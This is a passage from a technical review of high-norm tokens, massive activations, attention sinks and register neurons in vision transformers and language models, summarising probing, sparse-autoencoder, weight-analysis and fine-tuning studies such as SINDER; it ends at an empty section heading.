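PVT-b2 is an exception to this pattern. Its high-norm tokens are less useful than normal ones for predicting the class, and the probe always predicts their position correctly.

Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this to the architecture's convolutions. PVT-b2 uses them in every MLP, and also to create tokens from overlapping patches and to shrink the grid between stages. These convolutions tie each token in the final 7 by 7 grid to a place in the image. Position accuracy rose steadily as the researchers narrowed the high-norm group from the top 50% of tokens to the top 2%.

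The convolutions explain why PVT-b2 retains position better than OpenCLIP-B, but not why the probe scores 100% on its high-norm tokens and only 38% on its normal tokens. One possible reason is that the same cell has the largest norm in nearly every image, so the probe only needs to learn to predict that cell. One cell in a 7 by 7 grid makes up 2.04% of all tokens, almost exactly the share that the cutoff selects. This explanation would also fit the finding that high norms in PVT-b2 are unrelated to redundancy. Counting how many different cells the high-norm tokens occupy would show whether it is correct.

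In Swin-S, high-norm tokens are slightly better than normal ones at predicting both pixels and class, so they do not lose local information in exchange for global information. *Norm or Direction?* (2026) tests two attention-free vision models derived from Mamba, a sequence model, by predicting the class from the 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens with the largest norms. In MambaOut, accuracy is highest with 5%, so the class information is concentrated in those tokens, but in VMamba, accuracy improves as more tokens are included.

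### Breaking the tokens into features

A class probe gives one score for a whole token. Sparse autoencoders can separate a token into features, and two studies have applied them to high-norm tokens.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) took two crops of the same image, offset by one patch horizontally and vertically. The overlapping patches have identical pixels in both crops but different position embeddings and slightly different surroundings. The shift often moved the high norms to other patches.

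Ro and colleagues measured the movement by comparing the [CLS] token's attention in the two crops using earth mover's distance, the average distance that attention weight must travel to turn one map into the other. In DINOv2-B, the distance was 0.61 for attention to normal tokens and 6.96 for attention to high-norm tokens, so whether a patch becomes high-norm depends heavily on its context. Ro and colleagues found high-norm tokens at DINOv2-B's second-to-last layer, although earlier studies had found none at the output. As in DINOv2-L, the final layer seems to hide them.

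They then scored each autoencoder feature by how far its activity moved between the crops. In the original CLIP's ViT-B/16, the features that moved most had an average activation of 83.5 on high-norm tokens and 1.7 on normal tokens. The stable features were more active on normal tokens, with an average activation of 31.5, compared with 10.4 on high-norm tokens.

Ro and colleagues interpret the moving features as global information, but the score measures only how much a feature moves. A feature that marked a token as high-norm and carried no information about the image would also move from patch to patch. Consistent with this, some of the moving features were most active on images with little in common, although others responded to related images.

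In a more informative experiment, they subtracted either the moving or the stable features from the final patch tokens, averaged the tokens over the image and trained a new ImageNet classifier. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.5% without the moving features and fell to 64.9% without the stable ones. Removing the moving features also improved accuracy for every size of DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT-III they tested. A classifier that sees all the patches evidently does not need what the moving features add.

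The moving features may still contain information about the class. In a CLIP ViT-L/14 with larger input images, removing the stable features raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%, so the remainder described the class very well. But the remainder also includes whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the moving features may not account for all of that accuracy.

In the second study, Varma and colleagues concluded that high-norm tokens carry mainly texture and background structure. Apart from the doubt about whether DINOv2-S has such tokens, their method of labelling features has a problem. For each feature, they had a vision-language model, Gemma 3, describe the nine patches where the feature was most active. If a high-norm token is at a patch of sky, this method describes the sky, even if the token has lost its local content and contains information about an aircraft elsewhere in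 the image.

Varma and colleagues also projected the tokens into CLIP's feature space and report that the results agreed with the labels. This check does not rely on descriptions of the patches. However, Varma and colleagues give no score for the agreement.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) warn more generally that an autoencoder can get an excellent score by reconstructing a single direction, even if it does poorly on everything else. This can happen when a few extremely large coordinates put most of the variation between tokens along that direction. Their main evidence comes from language models. On Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

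This matters for Ro and colleagues, whose autoencoders leave only about 0.1% of the variance unexplained for high-norm tokens in DINOv2. The image content of those tokens could be in a part that barely affects this percentage. Delisle and Tan also found that the features that seemed most important often did not reappear when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. This problem affected autoencoders that keep a fixed number of active features, including the type that Ro and colleagues used, but not those with a standard penalty on the total activation. Varma and colleagues describe the penalty in their methods but a fixed number of features in a figure, so it is unclear how far the problem applies to their autoencoders.

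### Readable information is not always used

The linear probes are strong evidence that an image's class can be read from high-norm tokens in several plain vision transformers. Darcet and colleagues also suggest that the model uses these tokens to "store, process and retrieve" global information. Retrieval requires a later layer to read the information and use it, and a probe cannot test whether that happens.

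The probes in these studies mostly use the network's output tokens, which no later layer can read. Probing ViT-g at every layer from about layer 15, where the high norms appear, would show whether class information reaches the high-norm tokens before [CLS]. If it appears in [CLS] first, the high-norm tokens are unlikely to be its source.

A probe also learns its own weights, so it can extract information that the next layer of the network, whose weights are fixed, may not use. This may happen in OpenCLIP, where high-norm tokens do not stand out in the value vectors. Darcet and colleagues therefore suggest that these tokens lie in the null space of the value matrix, the set of vectors that the matrix maps to zero. Anything in that null space would not reach other tokens through that attention head, even if a probe could easily read it. They based this suggestion on feature maps and left a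 proper test for later work.

The tokens could also contain class information as a side effect of the lazy aggregation that Shi and colleagues describe. A probe would find this information whether or not the network used it.

Low probe scores should also be interpreted cautiously. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) point out that their probes of trained registers measure what a particular readout can access, not everything the representation contains. Their registers also made an image's average colour easier to predict, so class is only one kind of global information to look for in high-norm tokens.

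To find out whether the network uses any of the information in high-norm tokens, researchers have to change the tokens and see what happens to the output. Swapping a high-norm token for one from a different image, for example, would keep the large norm but replace the image content. If the network uses that content, its output should shift towards the other image.

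## What are massive activations, and how do they relate to high-norm tokens?

A token's norm combines all of its coordinates, so it can be high because many of them are fairly large or because one is enormous. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues named these enormous values massive activations. They mostly studied language models, but they also found massive activations in large CLIP and DINOv2 models.

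"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" defines a massive activation as one whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state, which is the full set of token vectors after a given layer. In one hidden state of the language model LLaMA2-7B, the median was 0.2 and the five largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157. The first four are massive activations, but the fifth is not, because it is only about 800 times the median.

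A massive activation is a single value in one coordinate of one token. It differs from the outlier features described in earlier work on language models, which are coordinates that are large in many tokens at once. Sun and colleagues identified 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these coordinates had massive activations.

### Which vision transformers have them?

Sun and colleagues looked at the second-to-last layer of three ViT-L models. In two of them, CLIP and DINOv2, fewer than four activations were far larger than the rest. These massive activations were in the same coordinates for every image, but at different patches. The largest also stayed close to their average values across 1,000 images.

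The MAE model had no massive activations. Its coordinate 927 was large in every token, which makes it more like an outlier feature. Such a coordinate can't make one patch stand out, because it raises all the norms together. If it adds the same component to every key, it also raises all of a query's scores equally, which doesn't change the softmax output. These measured values support Darcet and colleagues' visual impression that an MAE of this size has no artifacts.

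The layer-by-layer measurements also showed no massive activations in DINOv2-S. This partly addresses the concern that the model might have a group of high-norm tokens that can't be seen in final-layer norms. The "outlier" tokens that Varma and colleagues studied in DINOv2-S probably had no massive activations.

Any token with a massive activation has a norm above 100, because a vector's norm is at least the magnitude of its largest coordinate. But a token can have a high norm without a massive activation. In ViT-g, which has 1,536 coordinates per token, a token whose coordinates all had magnitude 3.8 would have a norm of about 150.

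For the ViT-L versions of CLIP and DINOv2, the two measures seem to pick out the same tokens. In DINOv2-L, the massive activations appear in the later layers and are gone from the final output. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in that model's largest patch norm. The token counts also agree. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports about two or three tokens with extreme norms per image, out of 256 patches.

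The match between high-norm tokens and massive activations is less certain in models that Sun and colleagues did not test, such as DeiT-III. The Small version of DeiT-III has a continuous range of norms instead of a separate high-norm group, and its highest-norm tokens could have many moderately large coordinates rather than a few massive ones.

### What normalization does to the rest of the token

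Take a token with 1,024 coordinates, the width of ViT-L. Suppose that each coordinate has a size of 1.5, with about as many positive as negative. The norm is

$$\sqrt{1{,}024 \times 1.5^2} = 48.$$

Now set one coordinate to 150. The norm becomes

$$\sqrt{1{,}023 \times 1.5^2 + 150^2} \approx 157.$$

That single coordinate more than triples the token's length and accounts for 91% of its squared length.

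Before the next attention block, LayerNorm divides each coordinate by the standard deviation of the token's coordinates. In the original token, the standard deviation was 1.5, so each coordinate came out at 1 or −1. The large coordinate raises the standard deviation to about 4.9. After the division, the large coordinate is about 30, and the others shrink to about 0.3 or −0.3.

Suppose a second patch has the same large coordinate but shows something different, so its other coordinates are unrelated to those of the first. The large coordinate raises the cosine similarity of the two tokens from about zero to about 0.91. Each head computes its key and value as linear functions of the normalized token, so it gets nearly the same key and value from both patches unless its weights largely ignore the large coordinate.

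The value of 150 in this example is 100 times the typical coordinate, so it meets only the first part of the criterion. A value of 1,500 would meet both parts. The other coordinates would then shrink to about 0.03 of their usual size, and the similarity would exceed 0.99.

Sun and colleagues observed this effect in the language models LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2. After normalization, two tokens with massive activations became extremely similar, even though one was a word and the other a line break. The arithmetic is the same in a vision transformer. The similarity between the normalized tokens is one reason Sun and colleagues interpret massive activations as constant biases. They also tested this idea by setting the activations to zero or to their averages.

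High-norm tokens can have near-constant keys and values and still score highly on class probes if the class information is in the coordinates without the massive activation. In DINOv2-L, the massive activation has disappeared by the final output, so a probe there receives these other coordinates at an ordinary scale. An attention block in the middle of the network receives them at a much smaller scale.

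### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention from many other tokens. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, give a formal definition. Position $s$ is an $\epsilon$-sink for a set of queries $\mathcal{I}$ if

$$A_{is} \ge 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i \in \mathcal{I}.$$

They also measure a sink's strength as the average attention weight it receives from those queries. Neither measure depends on what the token contains or why it attracts attention.

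A modest difference in scores is enough to produce a sink. Suppose a query gives a score, or logit, of −3 to each of 256 patches and 4 to one sink. The sink's share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4} + 256\,e^{-3}} \approx \frac{54.6}{54.6 + 12.7} \approx 0.81.$$

Each of the other patches receives about 0.07%. The largest share depends on the gap between the scores and on the number of patches. With 1,024 patches and the same scores, it drops to 52%.

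The signs in this example follow Sun and colleagues' measurements in LLaMA2-7B, where scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative and scores for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive. A near-constant key makes this pattern easy to learn, because the queries only have to align with one fixed direction.

The sink's effect on the head's output depends on the sink's value vector. In the example, every query receives 0.81 times the sink's value plus 0.19 times the average of the other tokens' values. If the sink's value is close to zero, the head adds much less than usual. If it has an ordinary length, the head adds nearly the same vector to every token.

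Fesser and colleagues found two groups of attention sinks in DINOv2's largest model. Sinks in the first group, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length. Those in the second group, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and produced nearly the same update for every token. Attention maps alone are not enough to tell the two groups apart.

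The sink also changes position with depth. In DINOv2-L, DINOv2-G and an OpenCLIP ViT-L/16, Fesser and colleagues found that [CLS] received the most attention in early layers and patch tokens did in deeper ones. Only some heads have a sink. In DINOv2-L, certain heads had one on nearly 80% of inputs, while neighbouring heads never did. Averaging attention maps over heads hides this difference.

In one image processed by CLIP's ViT-L/14, Lu and colleagues found that the tokens that would become sinks attended mainly to themselves and to [CLS] in layers 9 and 10. In layers 11 to 13, these tokens attracted a large proportion of the attention from all tokens. Sun and colleagues report the first massive activations in CLIP ViT-L at layer 13. Attention may start to concentrate slightly before the activations meet Sun and colleagues' criterion for being massive, although the two groups may number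 the layers differently.

Lu and colleagues then masked the strongest sink from layer 9 onwards and reran those layers. Another patch developed a very high norm and replaced it as the sink. When they masked that patch too, a third appeared, and the replacements emerged in a roughly fixed order. CLIP evidently does not depend on any particular patch, since several patches in an image can serve as its sink.

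### First words and full stops

In language models, massive activations appear at much more predictable positions. Sun and colleagues found them at the first token of the text in every model they studied. Some models also had them at delimiters, such as full stops and line breaks, or at words with little meaning of their own.

| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | Largest value | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
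| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | First token, first full stop or line break | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | First token only | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token, delimiters, words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

These models are autoregressive, so each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, and the first token can attend only to itself. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in the vocabulary of seven language models in the first position. In each model, more than 98% of the tokens developed massive activations there, but the same tokens rarely did so at later positions.

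A vision transformer has no such position, because every token can attend to every other. Which patches are used depends somewhat on position, as the stripes in DINOv2 showed, but also on the image. There is still a parallel with delimiters. Sun and colleagues suggest that a full stop is a suitable place for a constant because little meaning is lost, and Darcet and colleagues give a similar explanation for redundant patches.

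Massive activations also appear earlier in language models than in vision transformers. They appear at layer 2 of 32 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 of 40 in LLaMA2-13B, but at layer 13 of 24 in CLIP ViT-L. Sun and colleagues propose that a language model needs a few layers to process a token's meaning, and perhaps pass it to other tokens, before it can reuse that token. A vision transformer may need more layers because it first has to identify which patches are dispensable, but no experiment has tested this.

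In language models the rise is also abrupt. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces it to one layer, after which the token's direction stays stable. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe a sharp rise, a long plateau and a sudden fall. The fall happens when one or a few late blocks add values of the opposite sign. The drop at the last layer of DINOv2-L looks like the same kind of cancellation.

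Massive activations are usually larger in language models than in vision transformers. The largest in LLaMA2-70B exceeds 15,000, while the high-norm tokens in DINOv2's ViT-g have output norms in the hundreds, and no coordinate can be larger than its token's norm. Massive activations in language models also vary little between texts. Across 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-13B averaged 1,277.5 in magnitude, with a standard deviation of 14.6.

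### Can a model have one without the other?

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur at the same tokens, which suggests that one causes the other. To test this, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design or training at a time.

The table shows some of the results. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The sink ratio reflects how many attention heads have a strong sink.

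| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head, set by the current token | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
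| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Training loss only at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

The three changes to normalization reduced the largest activation by a factor of 7 to 40 but did not remove the sinks. The second normalization limits how much any block can add to a token. The bounded function treats each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate cannot shrink the others. The model with the bounded function still used the first token as its sink, but without a massive activation.

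The last two rows show the opposite effect. When the training loss covered only positions far into the text, most sinks disappeared while the massive activations grew. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help an attention head ignore distant text when only nearby words matter.

The gate, which lets a head reduce its own output directly, nearly eliminated both attention sinks and massive activations. This suggests that in ordinary language models, attention sinks substitute for such a gate. A gate that could not respond to the current token left both largely intact, with a sink ratio of about 41% and a largest activation of 1,884.

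These results show that a language model can have strong sinks without massive activations. They do not show that the two are unrelated in ordinary models, where normalization turns tokens with massive activations into nearly identical vectors and so provides a convenient key for a sink. The researchers draw the same distinction. Most of the changes suppressed massive activations rather than eliminating them, since only one brought the largest activation below 100.

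Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose that the causal influence runs from sinks to massive activations, by way of the training signal. During training, each token's output produces a gradient, which says how that output should change. The attention weights that carry values forward also carry these gradients back. For a sink at position $s$, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to its value is

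$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_t A_{ts}\, g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$. A sink has a large weight $A_{ts}$ for many tokens, so their gradients add up there. In the models that Chen, Lin and Yao measured, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

Normalization can reduce this gradient. Dividing a token by its overall size in the forward pass also divides the gradient by about the same amount in the backward pass. A token with a massive activation therefore passes a weaker gradient to earlier layers. On this account, the network learns massive activations because they limit the gradient at the sink.

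Chen, Lin and Yao tested the idea with a change they call V-scale, which multiplies each value vector $v$ by

$$\frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2 + C},$$

where $C$ is a learned constant for each head. Sinks tend to have short value vectors, so the factor is small for them and weakens the gradient that flows back through their values. Longer value vectors barely change. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale lowered the typical gradient ratio at the first token from 40.3 to 5.6. It clearly reduced the massive activations there and in a model with 1 billion parameters, while the sinks remained and became slightly stronger in several layers.

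V-scale also changes the values themselves, so a control version of the smaller model was trained with only the gradients changed. Its massive activations shrank in much the same way, which is good evidence that gradients influence the size of massive activations in these models.

The runs with training loss only at distant positions are harder to explain this way. Their sinks had mostly disappeared, yet their massive activations were larger than in the original model. A sink ratio counts only heads above a threshold, so many weak sinks might together still produce a strong gradient. Measuring the gradients in those runs would show whether they do.

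All of these training experiments used language models, and Chen, Lin and Yao limit their conclusions to one common language model design. Their gradient formula does not require autoregressive attention, so their argument could also apply to vision transformers. In the earlier example with 256 patches, the weights that carry gradients back to the sink total about 208, compared with about 0.19 for an ordinary patch. But the sink's position in a vision transformer varies from image to image, and no one has reported training a vision transformer with V-scale.

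There is some indirect evidence that sinks in vision transformers do not need massive activations. [CLS] already attracts the most attention in the early layers of DINOv2-L, where Sun and colleagues found no massive activations. However, [CLS] could receive more attention than any other token without being a strong sink.

Gating may also work differently in vision transformers than in language models. Fesser and colleagues report that it removed the sinks with near-zero values from vision transformers but increased the number of sinks that add a shared vector to every token. If so, a gate replaces only one of the two functions of sinks.

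### Two kinds of sink in vision-language models

A vision-language model passes an image through a vision transformer, converts the resulting patch tokens to the language model's embedding width, and gives them to the language model along with the text. Sinks can therefore originate in either component. Some patch tokens already have high norms when they leave the vision transformer, while others have ordinary norms at that point and become sinks inside the language model.

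Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, distinguished the two and focused on the encoder's sinks. They improved the performance of vision-language models by moving these tokens within the input, without further training, and also trained a version that converts sinks and other tokens separately. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found that the language model largely ignores the encoder's high-norm tokens. The two results are compatible, because a token the model ignores by default may still be useful in a different place or form.

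The language model's own visual sinks have large values in the same coordinates as its text sinks. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest in *See What You Are Told* that the visual sinks are inherited from the language model. They also found that these sinks are mostly in the image background.

Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, looked for massive activations on image tokens in 25 vision-language models. They excluded tokens that already had values of 100 or more in the relevant coordinates when they entered the language model, so their results do not cover the encoder's high-norm tokens. Using Sun and colleagues' criterion, they found massive activations on image tokens in ten of the models, affecting 1.7% to 100% of images depending on the model.

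The largest value was at most 877 times the median in the fifteen models and at least 5,278 times the median in each of the ten. Any threshold between those two ratios would therefore split the models the same way.

The number of tokens that qualify depends heavily on the criterion. Kang and colleagues tested whether a coordinate exceeded 20 times the root mean square of its own token. In 21 of the 25 models, that test selects 83% to 100% of all image tokens. In the worked example above, the coordinate of 150 passes this test because it is about 30 times the token's root mean square, but it fails the stricter test because it is only 100 times the typical coordinate.

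Ngnawé and colleagues measured attention sinks separately, counting an image token as a sink if it received at least 30% of the attention from the text to the image. In nine of the ten models with massive activations, about 97% of the runs with a massive activation also had a sink, compared with under 1% of the other runs. In the tenth, Molmo2-8B, only 24% to 34% of the runs with a massive activation had a sink. Some of the fifteen models without massive activations also had sinks.

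Massive activations on image tokens also depend on the massive activation at the start of the text. When the researchers blocked the affected image token from attending to that text token, the image token's massive activation disappeared on 75% to 100% of images. In nine of the ten models, the image token's massive activation also forms in a later layer than the text token's.

In the language model, massive activations usually occur in image tokens that are among those with the least in common with the rest of the image, as measured by how far each token extends along the average direction of the others. Across the ten models, these tokens fell in the lowest tenth on this measure in 43% to 100% of affected images. High-norm patches in a vision encoder, by contrast, tend to resemble their neighbours. The two findings need not conflict, because the first comes from comparing each token with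 the whole image after the encoder's last layer, and the second from comparing neighbouring patches before its first layer.

Small changes to the image can create, remove or move these massive activations. Changing each colour value by at most one step out of 255 was enough to create or remove them in nine of the ten models, and the models' yes-or-no answers stayed the same in at least 93% of attempts. Preventing massive activations from forming on image tokens barely changed the outputs of eight models, but considerably changed the captions from Molmo2-8B and Pixtral-12B. All of these tests left the massive activation at the start of the text in place, so they do not show how the models would perform without any massive activations.

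## How does a network create high-norm tokens?

Jiang and colleagues measured patch norms separately after each attention block and each MLP in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and DINOv2-L. In both models, the norms jumped suddenly after a single MLP, in layer 6 of ViT-B/16 and layer 17 of DINOv2-L.

The large norm appears before the sink, since [CLS] starts attending strongly to a few patches only after this MLP. The measurement covers only [CLS], so it does not show when the other patches start attending to those few.

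### Register neurons

To find the MLP neurons involved, Jiang and colleagues averaged the activation of every layer-6 neuron in OpenCLIP, both at the patch with the highest norm and at a randomly chosen ordinary patch. At the high-norm patch, fewer than 10 neurons were consistently very active and most were close to zero. The ordinary patch had no such group of active neurons. In layer 17 of DINOv2-L, fewer than 25 neurons stood out in the same way.

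These neurons, which Jiang and colleagues call register neurons, were active at all the high-norm patches in an image and almost nowhere else. Maps of their activations nearly matched the map of output norms.

Some neurons in earlier layers of OpenCLIP have activation maps that line up with the final high-norm patches. Changing neurons in layer 5 or below also changed the activations in layer 6. The positions of the high-norm patches are therefore largely determined before the norms rise, and the layer-6 MLP amplifies an existing difference.

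To find register neurons automatically, Jiang and colleagues run a set of images through the model and mark every position where the token's norm exceeds a threshold. For each MLP neuron up to a chosen layer, they average the activation over the marked positions in each image, and then over all the images. The neurons with the highest averages are the register neurons.

| | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 |
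|---|---|---|
| MLP after which norms jump | Layer 6 of 12 | Layer 17 of 24 |
| Strongly active neurons in that MLP | Fewer than 10 | Fewer than 25 |
| Norm threshold in the search | 75 | 150 |
| Highest layer searched | 5 | 17 |
| Neurons selected | 10 | 45 |

The OpenCLIP search stops one layer before the norm jumps, so it finds the neurons that determine where high-norm tokens appear but leaves out the ones that add most of the norm. The DINOv2 search includes the layer where the norm jumps.

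The ranking uses activation alone, so a neuron can score well even if it is very active at every patch or its output vector is too short to affect the norms much. The method could select a few irrelevant neurons, and only an intervention can show whether the selected group controls the norms.

### Moving a high-norm token

Jiang and colleagues intervened while the model was processing an image. For each register neuron $i$, they took its highest activation at any position, copied it to a target patch $t$, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else:

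$$a_i(t) \leftarrow \max_p a_i(p), \qquad a_i(p) \leftarrow 0 \ \text{ for } p \neq t.$$

In both models, when the target was a random patch, only that patch had a high norm at the output, and the [CLS] token's strongest last-layer attention moved to it. The same procedure can create several high-norm tokens at once, arranged in a shape such as a heart. It can also move the high norms to an extra token outside the image.

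Two controls in OpenCLIP each used as many random neurons per layer as there were register neurons. The first copied each random neuron's own highest activation to the target patch. The second gave the random neurons the register neurons' activation values. The target's norm stayed low both times, so a high activation is not enough, and the register neurons' output vectors must also be unusual.

The output weights support this. In four register neurons from layer 5 of OpenCLIP, the largest weights were in the same few coordinates, including 408 and 579. Randomly chosen neurons from that layer had no such pattern. This pattern links the register neurons to massive activations, which also occur in a few fixed coordinates.

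Shared coordinates matter because the lengths of vectors add in full when the vectors point in the same direction. If ten neurons each add a vector of length 10 to a token, the sum has length 100 when the vectors all point the same way, but only about 32 when they are perpendicular to each other, as random directions in 768 dimensions nearly are.

### Covering written text

In a typographic attack, a word written on an object makes CLIP classify the image by that word. For example, CLIP might label a mug as pizza if "pizza" is written on it. Jiang and colleagues used this weakness to test what happens to a patch's content when its token becomes high-norm.

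The experiment used about 1,000 images from RTA-100, a dataset of objects with misleading text written over them. Text-recognition software located the largest area of text in each image, and the register neurons of OpenAI's CLIP were then used to move the high-norm tokens onto those patches. An attack counted as successful if the image's vector was closer to that of the caption for the written word than to that of the caption for the real object.

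| Treatment | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5% |
| Text area filled with its average colour | 7.6% |
| High-norm tokens moved onto the text | 7.5% |

Filling the area with its average colour removes the word before the first layer. Moving the high-norm tokens leaves the pixels intact, so the patch tokens still contain the word at the start, and other tokens could copy it from there. Since the two methods work equally well, little information about the word seems to reach the final summary through such copying.

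Jiang and colleagues conclude that the local content of a high-norm patch is lost from the computation rather than moved elsewhere. Their evidence is stronger than a failed pixel probe because it concerns the model's own output. But the token could still hold the word in its small coordinates, which LayerNorm shrinks so much that later blocks barely receive them.

The text covers about a tenth of the image, so the test also creates more high-norm tokens than usual. Moving the same number of high-norm tokens onto patches without text would show whether part of the drop comes from the general disturbance rather than from placing the tokens on the text.

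### Why would a search for image features miss these neurons?

Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the patches that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. One neuron might respond to wheels and another to the colour red. For a register neuron, this method would return pieces of sky, wall and road from unrelated images, and researchers might label it "plain background".

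That label would be misleading. Most plain patches do not become high-norm, and Ro and colleagues found that shifting the crop by one patch can move the high norms elsewhere. The label would also leave out that the neuron makes one token very long in a fixed direction.

Jiang and colleagues therefore describe the neurons' role as independent of the image, and argue that correlating activity with image features cannot reveal it. They found the neurons by correlating activity with the norm of a later token, which is a property of the network itself. The neurons' activity still depends on the image, which affects where they are active. A correlation between activity and low image detail could give a researcher a useful clue, but it would not explain the neurons' effect on the token.

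### Predicting the direction from the weights

*SINDER* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2024) examined whether the direction of the high-norm tokens can be derived from the weights of whole layers, without any image. It used ViT-g, the largest DINOv2 model.

On 500 ImageNet images, the high-norm tokens had an average norm of 434.0, compared with 57.6 for normal tokens, and they pointed in almost the same direction. Within an image, the average angle between two high-norm tokens was 3.1 degrees, versus 72.8 degrees for all patch tokens. When Wang and colleagues averaged the high-norm tokens of each image, the mean angle between two images' averages was 5.5 degrees.

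They conclude that these tokens contain essentially no information about the image, which conflicts with the high scores on class probes. Their own measurements are compatible with the tokens containing some. Two vectors of norm 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart are separated by a distance of about 42, nearly three quarters of the length of a normal token. The angle is also larger between images than within them, even though averaging should have reduced it, so some of the difference must depend on the image.

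The near-constant direction reminded Wang and colleagues of the power method, a standard procedure in linear algebra. If a matrix multiplies a vector repeatedly, the vector usually turns towards one particular direction, wherever it started. It also grows without limit if the matrix stretches that direction by a factor greater than one. A vision transformer passes each token through dozens of layers, which could turn and stretch tokens in a similar way.

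A layer is not a matrix, so they approximated it by one. They assumed that the input consists of a single token. Softmax over one token always gives a weight of 1, which reduces the attention block to its value and output matrices. They ignored LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation. For the curved part of the MLP, they fed in 100,000 random inputs and fitted the matrix that best reproduced the outputs. With $A$ for the attention block and $C$ for the MLP, and leaving out constant terms, layer $i$ becomes

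$$E_i = (I + C_i)(I + A_i), \qquad G_i = E_i E_{i-1} \cdots E_0.$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the running vector to which each block adds its output, and $G_i$ represents the combined effect of all layers up to layer $i$.

Every matrix has an input direction that it stretches the most, called the leading right singular vector. The matching output direction is the leading left singular vector, and the stretch factor is the leading singular value. Wang and colleagues predict that the high-norm tokens at layer $i$ lie along the leading left singular vector of $G_i$.

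After layer 20 of 40, this prediction is very close to the measured direction. Even a simpler version that uses only one layer's attention matrix stays within 40 degrees of that direction after layer 19. This is far better than chance, because two random directions in 1,536 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular.

The match is weaker in layers 15 to 19, where the high-norm tokens first separate from the rest. The theory therefore explains the final direction of these tokens better than the step that creates them. It also cannot explain why only some tokens are affected, since it applies the same matrix to every token.

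### Repairing the weights

Wang and colleagues first capped the singular values of every linear layer at a fixed limit. This reduced the token norms and the number of high-norm tokens, which supports the idea that large singular values are involved in creating them. When the limit was too low, the feature maps deteriorated.

The paper's repair method, also called SINDER, is a short round of fine-tuning. For each training image, it goes through the layers in order and looks for tokens whose alignment with the predicted direction is more than four standard deviations above the image's average. At the first layer with at least three such tokens, it compares each of them with a weighted average of the surrounding 3 by 3 block. Tokens close to the predicted direction get little weight in that average. The training loss is the distance between the token and the average, so fine-tuning makes the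 affected tokens more like their neighbours.

Only the singular values in the ten layers before that point can change, except those of the query and key matrices. The singular vectors stay fixed. The run used 30,000 ImageNet images without labels and took about six hours on one V100 GPU.

The restrictions were necessary. When Wang and colleagues trained all singular values and the bias terms together, nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet fell from the original model's 83.53% to 6.64%. With the restrictions, it was 83.51%.

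The table compares the repaired ViT-g with the original and with a ViT-g trained with registers. The depth rows give errors, so lower is better.

| Test on frozen features | Original | Trained registers | SINDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear classifier (%) | 86.53 | 87.10 | 86.29 |
| ADE20k segmentation, linear | 48.83 | 49.03 | 51.11 |
| VOC 2012 segmentation, linear | 83.05 | 83.27 | 84.63 |
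| VOC 2012 segmentation, no labels | 55.8 | 48.9 | 62.9 |
| NYUd depth, linear on last layer | 0.370 | 0.367 | 0.337 |
| NYUd depth, larger decoder | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.249 |

SINDER beats both other models on segmentation and on depth estimation with a simple readout. It is slightly worse on classification and on depth estimation with a larger decoder, which can probably compensate for a few bad patches by itself.

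SINDER's gains may not come only from removing high-norm tokens. Trained registers also remove them, but raise the ADE20k score by 0.2 points, compared with 2.28 for SINDER. SINDER's loss makes the affected tokens resemble their neighbours, and smoother features suit segmentation because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same category. Applying the same loss to randomly chosen normal tokens would separate the effect of smoothing from the effect of removing high-norm tokens. Wang and colleagues also used ADE20k scores to compare settings of the method, although most of the sensible settings gave similar results.

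### Do the two accounts describe the same thing?

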